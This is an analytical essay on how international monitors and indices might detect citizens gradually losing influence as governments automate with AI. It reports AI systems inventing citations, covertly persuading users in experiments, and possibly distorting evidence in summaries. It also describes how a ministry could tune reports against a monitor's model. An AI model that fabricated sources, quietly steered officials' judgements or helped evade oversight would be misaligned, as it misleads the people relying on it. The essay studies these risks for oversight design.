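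The way analysts build an index can also hide a shared decline. Suppose three countries score 80, 60 and 40 for citizens' influence, and each then loses 15 points. If the index reports only how far each country is from the average, it will show +20, 0 and −20 both before and after. The Worldwide Governance Indicators had a version of this problem because the method did not let the global average vary over time. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues changed the model to let it vary, added a 0-to-100 scale anchored to fixed benchmark countries, and recalculated the scores back to 1996. The indicators can now register a worldwide fall in the quality of government, provided the underlying surveys and expert assessments reflect it.

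### Ten reviewers with one blind spot

A large enough group of poor reviewers would probably detect the change if each had an independent chance of noticing it. Suppose ten organisations each review a country, and each has a 20% chance of noticing that citizens have lost influence. The probability that all ten miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so there is about an 89% chance that at least one notices.

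Now suppose there is a 50% chance that something blinds all ten together, such as a shared source of data that has stopped recording what matters. For each reviewer's average to stay at 20%, each must have a 40% chance of noticing when nothing blinds them. The chance that at least one notices is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), which is about 50%. Each reviewer is as good as before, but the group is much worse. The general formula is:

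P(at least one notices) = (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p/(1 − c))ⁿ)

Here n is the number of reviewers, p is each reviewer's average chance of noticing the change, and c is the chance that a shared blind spot keeps all of them from noticing it. The formula works as long as c is no greater than 1 − p. The result can't exceed 1 − c, however many reviewers there are.

| Chance that all are blind together (c) | 1 reviewer | 10 reviewers | 20 reviewers | Ceiling |
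|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 83% | 89% | 90% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or c for any real group of monitors. But they show why differences among reviewers matter more than the number of reviewers. In the 50% case, adding ten more reviewers of the same kind barely changes the chance of detection. Adding one who is no better than the others but does not share their blind spot raises it from 50% to 60%.

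A shared blind spot also makes clean reports less reassuring. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has changed, and that reviewers never raise false alarms. Ten clean reports should cut that estimate to about 10% if the reviewers are independent, but only to about 33% if there is a 50% chance that none of them can see the change.

Reviewers could share a blind spot because they trained in the same universities, learned the same definition of good government, or use the same AI tools. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) found that when language models disagreed with V-Dem's experts, each model tended to err in a consistent direction, some too pessimistic and others too generous.

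The statistical methods that protect an index from bias can make it slower to respond to an early warning. V-Dem's model gives less weight to experts whose ratings move in a different direction from their colleagues'. This sensibly limits the effect of one overly pessimistic expert, but it would also discount the first expert to notice a real loss of influence. Knutsen and colleagues concede that the model probably could not correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at the same time. Nor could it correct for all of them missing the same change.

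V-Dem has tried to reduce this risk. Since 2020, it has asked new experts who rate recent years also to rate selected earlier dates, going back to 1900, which should give them a longer view. The experts rate specific matters, such as election violence, instead of democracy as a whole, so a general mood is less likely to affect their scores. But this also means they may never be asked whether the government still needs its citizens.

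### Official statistics

The IMF, the World Bank, the OECD and UN agencies all use figures from countries' own statistical offices, so a weak national survey can mislead all of them at once. A reviewer looking for gradual disempowerment would especially need good figures on employment and wages, because they show whether a government still depends on its workers.

Several rich countries have had trouble producing such figures. In 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting consumer prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo because it lacked the resources. That August, President Trump dismissed the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after it published weak job figures, and accused her without evidence of manipulating them. The dismissal showed her successors that they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome report, though it did not make any figure less accurate.

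The response rate for Britain's Labour Force Survey, the source of its unemployment rate, fell to about 17% in 2023, and the Office for National Statistics was still trying to repair the survey in 2025. A low response rate does the most harm when the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Suppose 100 people in every 1,000 have lost their jobs to AI, and only 10% of them answer the survey, compared with 20% of everyone else. The survey will reach 10 of the displaced and 180 others, giving an estimate that about 5% of the population is displaced when the true figure is 10%. Statisticians can correct for differences in age or region, but they can't fully correct for a difference they don't know about.

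Statistical offices are unlikely to decline at the same pace everywhere, and reviewers have other sources, including tax records and household surveys by private organisations. A weak survey in one country would deprive every monitor of good data on that country, but they could still assess the others. Detection would suffer more if many governments cut the same kind of survey in the same years, for instance because they all needed less information about workers.

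### Countries that change later

The strongest reply to this is that countries will not change at the same time. As long as the global South lags behind the global North in adopting AI, reviewers can compare the two, much as Andersen and Ross needed countries without oil to see oil's effects.

Suppose researchers track how often policy matches what most people want. In a country that automates its government early, the rate falls from 40% to 30% over ten years. In a similar country that has barely started, it falls from 42% to 41%. The early country's rate fell nine points more, which is evidence that something specific to that country, quite possibly AI, has reduced its citizens' influence. If the late country automates over the next ten years and also falls to 30%, a reviewer with no earlier data will see two similar countries and no sign that either has declined.

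The best chance of detecting the change may come while some countries have automated and others have not, but researchers have to collect data in the later countries before they automate. They also need to compare countries that are otherwise alike. Comparing Germany with Malawi would reveal little, because they differ in so many other ways. Neighbouring countries with similar institutions would make a better comparison, and so would regions of one country that automate the same service in different years.

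To tell which governments handed work to AI early and which did so late, reviewers would need to know which decisions and posts each government had handed over in each year. General figures on AI use would not be enough either, because a country where most people use chatbots may still have a civil service staffed entirely by people, and a much poorer country may have handed its border checks or benefit payments to software.

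### How long reviewers might have

Sahoo's simulation is an attempt to estimate how long such a window could last. It tracks C, the capacity of people in an institution to challenge and change what an AI system recommends. Capacity changes each year according to this equation:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − αU)

D is the share of decisions the institution makes without human deliberation, from 0 to 1. U is 1 in a year when people do not use their capacity and 0 otherwise. δ and α are the rates at which the institution loses capacity through delegation and disuse. In a second equation, D = f(S, 1/C), delegation grows when attention-grabbing crises dominate (S) or when capacity (C) is already low. The two equations form a loop in which people who are less able to check the AI hand over more decisions, which further weakens their ability to check it.

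Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If AI makes every decision and people never practise, the institution keeps 83% of its capacity each year and has about 6% left after 15 years. If AI makes half the decisions and people stay in practice, it keeps 96% each year and still has 54% after 15 years.

In the simulation, capacity falls below the point of practical recovery within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes. With safeguards, such as public registers for challenging AI decisions and rules that guarantee attention to high-impact problems, this takes 25 to 35 years, though a chart in the same paper gives 25 years, plus or minus four. Only redesigning institutions, including protected budgets and decisions reserved for human deliberation, prevents the collapse.

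The figure of 15 to 20 years is an illustration, not a forecast, because Sahoo assumed the rates that determine it. The rates come from studies of subjects as different as outsourcing, prison privatisation and working memory, and some of these studies measured losses by the month while others measured them by the year. With lower rates, the point of no return came after 40 to 50 years, and with higher rates it came after 8 to 12. The paper also gives no formula for f and no value for the point of no return, so a reader cannot reproduce the result.

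The claim that ordinary safeguards only delay the loss is also less informative than it looks. The first equation does not allow capacity to grow, so any institution that keeps delegating a fixed share of its decisions, however small, must eventually lose nearly all its capacity. Real institutions can add capacity by hiring and training people. The recovery Sahoo reports under the full redesign must come from something the published equation leaves out.

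Sahoo tests the idea against the US federal budget and reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007, or about 86% of all federal spending, to $92 billion in 2024. The 2007 figures can't both be right, since they imply a total federal budget of about $175 billion in a year when the government spent well over $2 trillion. The simulation therefore has no sound empirical support, although it shows what someone would have to measure to provide it.

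The range of dates still matters for planning reviews. The UN completed three rounds of its human rights reviews between 2008 and early 2022, taking four to five years for each. If Sahoo's central estimate were right, each country would be reviewed only three or four times before the loss became hard to reverse. Safeguards that delayed that point by ten years would allow about two more reviews. Few of the people who carried out the first review would still be there for the last, so their successors would need the original questions and raw answers, as well as the published report, to notice a slow change.

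## When AI writes the analysis

Governments and international organisations now use language models to draft, translate and summarise some of their documents, so even a complete archive of raw answers might not contain what people said. A model can save a reviewer weeks of reading, but it can also leave out the one important complaint, and the published report would look much the same.

### From a village to an international report

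Suppose the government of the imaginary country with the closed hospitals holds a consultation on rural health and receives 40,000 replies. Most ask for the hospitals to reopen, and several thousand add that they have asked before and nobody listened. An official has a language model sort the replies by theme. Its summary lists "access to healthcare" first and puts the complaints about being ignored under "communication".

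The ministry uses this summary in its report to an international organisation, and software translates the report into English. At the organisation, a search tool goes through several hundred documents and gives a reviewer the 20 passages that seem most relevant to public participation. The reviewer drafts an assessment with another model's help, and an editor uses a model to shorten it for publication.

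| Stage | What a model might do | How evidence of lost influence could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' replies | Sort and count them | "Nobody listens" becomes a complaint about communication |
| National report | Draft it | The text gives the number of replies but not what the government did about them |
| Translation | Translate it | A word that means "informed" becomes "consulted" |
| Reviewer's reading | Choose the passages | The villagers' complaint never reaches the reviewer |
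| Assessment | Suggest a judgement | 40,000 replies count as strong participation |
| Published summary | Shorten it | The reviewer's one reservation goes |

People made all these mistakes before they had language models. Officials have always written bland summaries, and a tired reviewer may skip more than a model would. But producing an extra summary with a model takes little effort, so a document may now go through more of them. If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping the complaint about being ignored, the complaint survives two summaries 64% of the time and five summaries only 33% of the time.

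The citizens may have used a model too. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by 2024 models had written or substantially changed about 18% of the text in complaints to a US consumer finance regulator. That could help people who find official letters hard to write. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it could go wrong. Someone who values a forest, but has no time to write to the authorities about a plan to clear it, asks an AI to draft the comment. If the draft misstates that person's view, the authorities will count an opinion the person doesn't hold.

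Delegating judgement to a model is different from getting its help with wording, such as grammar corrections. A model that picks the 20 passages is deciding what counts as evidence, even though the task looks clerical. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether a different output from the model could have changed the finding.

### How much officials and international staff use AI

The available figures measure either AI-like wording in published texts or staff members' own accounts of their AI use. Neither shows how often a model has shaped a finding.

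Liang and colleagues examined 15,919 press releases from UN country teams, the groups of UN agencies working in a particular country. They estimated that language models had generated or modified 3.1% of the text in early 2023, 10.1% by that autumn and 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024. Teams in Latin America and the Caribbean reached about 20%. The 3.1% may be mostly error, since the same method gave 2–3% for company press releases written before ChatGPT existed. Growth slowed in 2024, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that text from newer models may be harder to detect. These figures are more than two years old, and press releases are very different from country assessments.

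In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) took 1,400 texts from each of the UK and Swedish parliaments, all from 2014 to 2020. They had one model summarise each text, then had models write a new text from the summary alone. They trained a classifier to tell the human versions from the AI versions by their words and pairs of words, then ran it on 4,209 UK written statements and 13,565 Swedish motions published between 2021 and April 2026.

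| Share of texts that the classifier flagged | 2021 (Sweden: 2021–22) | 2026 (Sweden: 2025–26) |
|---|---|---|
| UK statements, judged as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| UK statements, at least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions, judged as a whole | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| Swedish motions, at least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |

Hardly any politician could have used a chatbot in 2021, so the figures in the first column are false positives. Subtracting them leaves about 13% of UK statements in early 2026 with some AI text. The error rate may have changed as political vocabulary did. The UK paragraph figure had already risen to 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only that November. The much lower whole-text figure suggests that most British politicians who used AI had it write or rework only part of a statement.

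Written statements, which ministers use to inform Parliament, are closer than press releases to the documents that a monitoring body reads. None of the British or Swedish texts disclosed any use of AI. Politicians have a reason not to disclose it, since only 4% of people in a British survey from June 2026 said they would trust AI to make government decisions, according to Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026).

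The UN's official record of its own AI use consists mostly of projects. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (December 2024) describes how agencies were using AI, from predicting humanitarian needs to translating documents. Smith (2026) reported in *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* that a later count found more than 700 pilot projects for 2024–25. Sameer Chauhan, who directs the UN's International Computing Centre, told Smith that very few reach completion.

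But a list of pilot projects misses the kind of use most likely to affect a review, such as an official pasting a national report into a chatbot and asking for the main points. Chauhan said UN organisations have at least Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini. Khuloud Odeh, the chief information officer of the International Telecommunication Union, said staff were likely to experiment whether or not their employer supported it.

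The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) collected 1,729 survey responses in January 2026 from humanitarian workers in more than 120 countries. Three-quarters of respondents used AI daily or weekly, mainly for writing, research, pulling information together and translating. Almost 30% used AI agents, which can take actions for them. More than half (54%) believed that AI had led to better decisions, up from 38% about eight months earlier.

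The respondents chose to take part, so people who like AI may be overrepresented. Almost half worked in sub-Saharan Africa, and only 2.4% in Western Europe. Most deliver or manage aid, so the survey is weak evidence about how IMF economists or human rights reviewers in Geneva use AI. It does suggest that staff use models for more than wording, since "research" includes choosing what to read.

### Invented sources

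In April 2026, South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy that would have set up several new AI watchdogs. Scroll.in reported that at least six of the 67 sources in its bibliography did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He admitted that his department had missed them before it asked the public to comment, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026).

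The mistake came to light quickly because anyone could look up the titles. False references in research are harder to deal with, because expert panels build on the literature and rarely check every source behind every paper they cite. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references were untraceable even before language models became common, usually because of formatting errors or obscure publications, so the paper measured how far the untraceable share had risen above that earlier level.

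Papers from 2025 in four large collections contain an estimated 146,932 invented references. The data stop in August, so the total depends on the trend having continued to December. The false references were spread thinly across many papers. They were most common in the Social Science Research Network, a collection of preprints in social science, law and the humanities, where they made up 1.91% of references by August 2025, compared with 0.27% in the peer-reviewed journals of PubMed Central. A reviewer studying how governments respond to citizens would mostly need social science research.

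Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references and found that the journals had left in 85.3% of the false ones.

A *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a much lower rate, with a fabricated reference in one biomedical paper in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate implies roughly one false reference for every seven PubMed Central papers, which have about 51 references each. Different methods probably explain much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues counted fabrications they had identified, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess without establishing that any particular reference was false. Both rates rose steeply, but a panel would worry far more about the higher one.

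Hallucinated references may already be getting rarer, and a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) on 28 November suggested that they "may be a thing of the past". Software can check whether a cited title exists, so these are the easiest of a model's errors to remove. But the papers from 2025 will stay in the literature, and a panel writing in 2027 or 2028 will draw on them.

An invented reference is also a sign that an author copied a model's output without checking it. The same author may have copied an inaccurate summary of a real paper, which a title search would not catch. A panel that removed every invented reference from its sources could still repeat those summaries in a report whose own references are all real.

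### Errors that point the same way

When many officials rely on a few models, their mistakes may resemble one another. Zhao and colleagues found that thousands of people who had never met had made the same kind of mistake, citing invented references that favoured prolific researchers. Some of the names in these references belonged to real researchers, who had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable genuine references. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors.

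A model that leaned this way would be a poor guide to gradual disempowerment. The best evidence about the closed hospitals might be a local sociologist's rarely cited study of three villages. If reviewers at ten organisations asked similar models for the leading research on the country's public services, all ten might read the same well-known economist and miss the sociologist. They would then share a blind spot, so adding more reviewers would be almost useless.

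Using several models would help if they made different mistakes, as the models tested against V-Dem's experts did, because comparing their answers would at least show where they disagree. The comparison would miss any assumption they all shared. Models learn from much of the same text, including decades of reports that use the number of replies to a consultation as a measure of participation, so they might all treat 40,000 replies as evidence of a healthy democracy.

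Models might also prefer text that other models wrote. If so, a search tool would favour a ministry's polished submission over a villager's letter without anyone intending it. A monitoring body could test its own tool by giving it villagers' complaints both in their original words and as rewritten by a model, then counting how often it selected each version.

### Deference to the machine

A reviewer can correct any of these errors by disagreeing with the model, but experiments by Geoff Tomaino and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to disagree with an AI than with a person. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's original view. Those who thought they were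 talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more (Tomaino 2026, *From People to Prompts*).

They saw little point in arguing with an AI because they thought it could not change its mind, not because they trusted it more. A reviewer, however, can delete a sentence without persuading the software. Professional reviewers also know more about their subject than most people know about exercise. The finding applies best to a busy reviewer who has a vague doubt about a summary and would have raised it if a colleague had written the text.

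Evidence from everyday use is more reassuring about how common such problems are. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

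Those conversations came from consumers, so they do not show how officials behave, but the categories also apply to officials' work. An official who asks a model how many hospitals a region has wants a fact, while one who asks whether the government consulted people fairly is handing over a value judgement, in the part of the work where reviewers have the fewest agreed standards. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to others is not harmful in itself, but becomes harmful when it leaves people with false beliefs or judgements that don't reflect their values.

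They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms than to conversations in general. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a tool improves someone's judgement. For the same reason, the 54% of humanitarian respondents who thought AI had improved decisions are weak evidence that it did.

### Quiet persuasion

Worse, somebody could tune a model to change officials' opinions without their noticing. A government might want reviewers to see automated ministries as progress, and so might a company that sells the software. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which frontier models changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the difference at about five points across nearly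 20,000 conversations.

In those conversations, people sat down to discuss a political issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to hidden persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

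Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli reviewed the earlier evidence and likewise found no sign that AI's persuasive power in studies had carried over outside them.

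This is good evidence that an ordinary assistant will not slowly convert the officials who use it to its views, but weaker evidence that it will not influence their reports. Most users ask about a given economic policy only occasionally, but an official who reviews public participation may ask about that subject all day. The participants also began with an opinion for the chatbot to argue against, and a reviewer new to a country may not have one.

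A model can change a report without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a reviewer believes that citizens have lost influence but uses an AI summary that leaves out the evidence. The published assessment will be wrong even if the reviewer's opinion hasn't changed, and an experiment that measures attitudes would record no effect. To test for this, researchers would have to give officials the same evidence with differently tuned assistants and compare the assessments they wrote.

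### When the companies under review supply the tools

The organisations that monitor governments buy much of their AI from companies that gradual disempowerment would make more powerful. If UN organisations all have at least Copilot and Gemini, a reviewer may use Microsoft's or Google's software to write about whether a government has become too dependent on either company. Both companies also employ members of the UN's scientific panel.

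Closer ties with technology companies are official UN policy. The UN Chief Executives Board says the priorities that UN committees set for adopting AI included "leveraging common partnerships with technology providers". Buying together could get small agencies better terms, but it would also put more of them on the same product. Magan Naidoo, the chief data officer of the World Food Programme, told Smith that working more closely with the private sector would speed up its work. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation accepted that companies have an important role but said the UN must hold on to its core values.

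None of this shows that a supplier has altered a tool to protect itself. That would be risky, since the company could lose many government customers if it leaked. Dependence is the more likely problem. An organisation that had trained its staff on one company's product and moved its archive there would find it expensive to switch. It might then hesitate to publish a report advising governments to buy less from that company. IMF staff had a similar difficulty with central bankers before 2008.

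When AI writes a monitor's analysis, it can choose evidence and propose conclusions, and its maker may stand to replace a large part of the government under review. Neither was true of the word processors that monitors have bought from large companies for decades, which raised little concern about their findings.

### How AI could help a monitor see more

The first argument for using AI is that monitors can read very little now. The UN's special rapporteur on judicial independence can visit very few countries. A small country's diplomats may have to review dozens of other states at the Human Rights Council, with perhaps one person to read all the documents. In both cases, the alternative to a model's summary is often that nobody reads the material, so even an imperfect summary would be an improvement.

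AI may help most where staff are scarcest. In the humanitarian survey, half of respondents in sub-Saharan Africa used AI daily, including 65% in Kenya and 60% in Sudan, compared with 39% in Western Europe, though the European sample was small. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy concluded that AI use was not spreading from rich countries to poor ones, at least in this line of work. If that is right, reviewers and researchers in poorer countries could use AI to examine rich governments more closely than they do today.

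UN bodies already use software to find patterns in more evidence than people could read. Smith reported that the International Computing Centre used an older form of AI to sift evidence of war crimes, and that the UN Refugee Agency used it in Somalia to predict where displaced people would arrive. Staff at another agency are working with refugees on a translation tool for a minority language. Such a tool could let a reviewer read complaints that nobody had translated.

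For gradual disempowerment, the most useful task would be comparing what people asked for with what their government did. Suppose a government made 10,000 decisions after public consultations over ten years, and in 200 of them it did the opposite of what most replies wanted without giving a reason. No monitoring team could read all the files. A model that found 90% of the 200 and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 9,800 would give reviewers 670 files to read, including 180 real cases.

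The reviewers would also need to check whether the model was missing cases, which they could do by reading 300 randomly chosen unflagged files. If the model worked as intended, they would usually find one missed case or none. If it could not recognise such cases at all, they would find about six. In total, they would read 970 files instead of 10,000.

A model could check a government's claims in the same way. If a ministry reported that it had answered 95% of petitions, a reviewer with access to the answers could count how many consisted of the same three paragraphs. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to help clean up the references they were checking, so AI can also help expose the errors that AI introduces.

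### What decides between the two outcomes

The same software could produce either the lost complaint or the 180 cases, depending partly on who chooses the question. A reviewer who asks a model to summarise a ministry's report will get the ministry's view of events, while one who asks it to find decisions that went against the replies will get something the ministry might never have written down. The reviewer has to suspect a loss of influence before asking for that, so AI can't replace an understanding of what to look for.

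The reviewer also needs the original documents. In the example, the monitor can check the model only because it holds all 10,000 files. If the government sends a summary and withholds the replies, even a better model at the monitoring body will not recover the villagers' complaint.

Reviewers create a further risk if they use the same model as the government. A ministry could put its draft report into the commercial assistant that the reviewers use, ask whether citizens have lost influence, and revise the text until the answer was no, even though every sentence might still be true. Officials have always tried to guess what reviewers will notice, but they have not been able to test their drafts on the reviewer first. This would be much harder if the monitor used several models or had people read some of the submissions.

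Staffing may matter most. In the example, one person could do the reading that used to need ten. If the organisation kept the other nine, they could visit the villages and question officials about the 180 decisions. If it let them go, it would produce the same number of reports for less money, and the remaining reviewer would be under pressure to skip the 300 unflagged files. UN bodies are adopting AI while their budgets shrink, which makes letting staff go more likely.

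Many organisations have not yet decided which tasks their staff may hand over to AI. In the humanitarian survey, only 23% of respondents said that their employer had a formal AI policy, and the figure for UN agencies was 39%. Without a policy, each employee decides alone, often close to a deadline, and readers of the published report cannot tell what a person judged and what a model did.

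## Ways of watching that do not run through governments

A monitoring body would still depend on its member governments even if the rules on AI were clear. But a few international arrangements give some of the governments' powers over monitors to others. A trade union can open a case against a government, a resident can send evidence to a treaty committee, and a university can publish scores for every country without asking permission.

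### Unions and employers at the ILO

In the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, governments share the votes with workers and employers. *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards* (Novitz and Hendy, 2026) explains that each country's delegation must include worker and employer representatives as well as officials. The ILO constitution gives governments 28 of the 56 seats on its Governing Body, and workers and employers 14 each. Ten of the government seats belong to states "of chief industrial importance", which are likely to automate early. Any 16 members can call a special meeting, according to the ILO (2023), so the workers need only two other members to call one.

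Unions and employers' associations can also accuse a government directly, through what the ILO calls a representation. *Representations regarding violations of ILO Conventions*, a guide by the human rights federation FIDH, describes the procedure. The association names a convention that the state has ratified and explains how the state has broken it. The Governing Body first decides, without discussing the merits, whether to admit the representation, then usually passes it to a committee of government, employer and worker members. Once the committee has reported, the Governing Body invites the government to the discussion and decides whether to publish the representation and the government's reply. FIDH counted 252 representations.

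One of them concerned Greece, which in 1994 moved its labour inspectors from central control to regional administrations. A federation of the labour ministry's employees complained that this broke the convention on labour inspection. The committee agreed, and in 1998 Greece reversed the change. The complainants worked inside the ministry and understood what had happened to it. A ministry run mostly by software would have few employees in that position. The same convention requires inspectors to be public officials with secure jobs, so a union might be able to complain if a government replaced them with software.

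In a 1999 case from Colombia, a union confederation complained on behalf of Indigenous communities. The committee found that the government had licensed an oil company, Occidental, to explore without first consulting the U'wa people, and that its decree on consultation gave Indigenous peoples too little chance to take part. That is close to a finding that a government had stopped listening. The committee could make it because an ILO convention obliges governments to consult Indigenous peoples. The villagers in the imaginary country with the closed hospitals would have no such convention to cite. FIDH also warns that a case can last several years without an interim result.

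The ILO's best-known recent case concerned Qatar, where migrant workers needed their employers' consent to change jobs and a permit to leave the country. In June 2014, delegates to the ILO filed a complaint about forced labour and labour inspection. In March 2016 the ILO gave Qatar a year to reform, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Qatar under scrutiny at ILO for forced labour treatment of migrant workers*. It closed the case in November 2017 after the government promised further changes. The Governing Body made that decision in 45 minutes, and it meant Qatar would not face a commission of inquiry, a rare sanction, according to Gulf Times' *ILO closes workers complaint against World Cup host*.

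In 2020 Qatar stopped requiring workers to get their employers' consent to change jobs, and more than 240,000 workers, about a tenth of the workforce, changed jobs in the following year. A new minimum wage also raised the basic pay of about 280,000. These figures come from *Labour reforms in Qatar* (2022), a note that staff of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) wrote with the ILO's Qatar office, so it relies partly on the ILO's account of its own success. But the note also quotes Amnesty International's finding that thousands of migrants still faced abuse, and reports that Qatar arrested at least 60 foreign workers in August 2022 after a protest over unpaid wages.

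The complaint succeeded as far as it did because unions outside Qatar could bring it, and they had nothing to fear from the Qatari police. Qatar also still needed foreign workers and was about to host a World Cup. A government that needed neither workers nor foreign goodwill would have had much less reason to negotiate.

Employers can obstruct the ILO too. In 2012, a dispute over the right to strike led to what La Hovary (2015) called a major challenge to the ILO's three-party structure. Eleven years of internal talks failed to settle it, according to Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*. In 2023, the workers' group persuaded the Governing Body to refer the dispute to the International Court of Justice, although the employers and several governments objected. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reported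 that the court held in May 2026, by ten votes to four, that the convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike, but did not define the right's scope. Novitz and Hendy stress that the court gave "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies.

The workers could not have won that referral alone. If all 56 members vote, a majority is 29, so with the employers opposed, the 14 workers need the votes of at least 15 governments.

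### Complaints from the public

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty among mostly European states, gives people rights to environmental information, to a say in environmental decisions and to challenge those decisions in court. Anyone can complain to its Compliance Committee that a state has broken the treaty, even if the breach did not harm them personally. Governments elect the committee's members, who serve in a personal capacity, and environmental groups may nominate candidates. The committee hears both sides and publishes its findings, which go to a meeting of the governments for endorsement.

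Its most revealing case was against the European Union. The campaign group ClientEarth complained in 2008 that environmental groups could rarely get EU courts to review EU decisions. The committee found a breach in 2017. The EU asked the other parties only to "take note" of the finding, and the governments, unable to agree, put off the decision for four years. But the finding was already public, and the EU could not change its text. In 2021, the EU amended its law, and the governments endorsed the finding that October.

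Belarus responded differently. The committee had found that Belarus harassed campaigners against a nuclear power station, and in 2021 the authorities dissolved an environmental group that had brought complaints. The other governments agreed to suspend Belarus's privileges under the treaty, and Belarus withdrew in 2022.

The treaty's requirement that officials take "due account" of the public's comments when they decide is unusually useful for detecting disempowerment. The committee interprets this as a duty to consider comments seriously, but not to accept them. A monitor could ask for evidence that officials considered the comments. However, a ministry with a language model could easily produce that evidence after it had already made the decision, by generating a courteous and well-reasoned reply to each of 40,000 villagers.

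### Petitions and shadow reports

Individuals can also petition the Human Rights Committee, if their state has accepted the procedure and they have first tried the national courts. In 1991, Nicholas Toonen, a campaigner in Tasmania, complained about Tasmanian laws that made sex between men a crime. The committee found in 1994 that the laws violated his privacy, although the police had never charged him. Australia's parliament overrode the laws that year, and Tasmania repealed them in 1997.

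A petition needs a victim and a right that the state has violated, and losing influence may involve neither. Mi'kmaq leaders complained that Canada had not given them seats at constitutional conferences on Indigenous rights. The committee held in 1991 that the right to take part in public affairs does not entitle an affected group to choose how it takes part. The villagers, who can vote, would probably lose for the same reason. States can also withdraw from the petition system, as Jamaica did in 1997 after petitions from prisoners facing execution.

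Shadow reports, which non-governmental organisations (NGOs) send to a UN committee alongside the government's own report, do not require a victim. In August 2018, members of the UN committee on racial discrimination confronted Chinese officials with reports that China was holding as many as a million Uyghurs in camps. China's submission had not mentioned the camps, and the evidence came largely from NGOs, researchers and journalists. China denied the allegation, then later that year described the camps as training centres. NGOs have less influence in the Human Rights Council's peer reviews, where UN staff condense their submissions into a short summary and only governments can make recommendations.

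### Measurement by universities

V-Dem depends least on governments. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden run it, choose the questions and publish the data. When they reclassified India as an electoral autocracy in 2021, India's foreign minister dismissed such foreign raters as self-appointed, but his government could not block the rating. V-Dem still gets some government money, and its funders have included Sweden's foreign ministry, Swedish and European research councils, and private foundations. Academics usually judge applications to research councils, so a minister who disliked a score could not easily cancel a grant, although a government could cut the council's whole budget.

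The table shows who controls each of the five things that governments usually supply.

| | Mandate | Money | People | Data | Approval of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO representations | Unions and employers start cases, under conventions that states ratify | Mostly governments | Governments, employers and workers | Complainant and government | Governing Body, half of it governments |
| Aarhus committee | The public starts cases, under a treaty | Governments | Independent members whom governments elect | Complainant and government | Committee; governments may endorse later |
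| Human rights petitions | Individuals start cases, if the state allows them | UN budget | Independent experts whom governments elect | Petitioner and government | Committee |
| Shadow reports | NGOs | NGOs' donors | NGO staff | NGOs' own research | NGOs |
| V-Dem | Researchers | Foundations, research councils, some governments | Academics and country experts | Experts' judgements and public facts | Researchers |

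### Formal rules and actual independence

Formal powers like these may be a poor guide to how free an organisation is. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), the political scientist Ranjit Lall compared 53 international organisations, mostly in aid, health and development, and measured each one's autonomy both on paper and in practice. Lall used charters and formal rules for the first measurement, and a survey of the organisations' heads and the organisations' accounts for the second. The measure had six parts. Three recorded whether the permanent staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the governing body's agenda. The fourth gave 1 for majority voting and 0 for unanimity. The last two recorded how much money came from non-state donors and how much the organisation earned itself.

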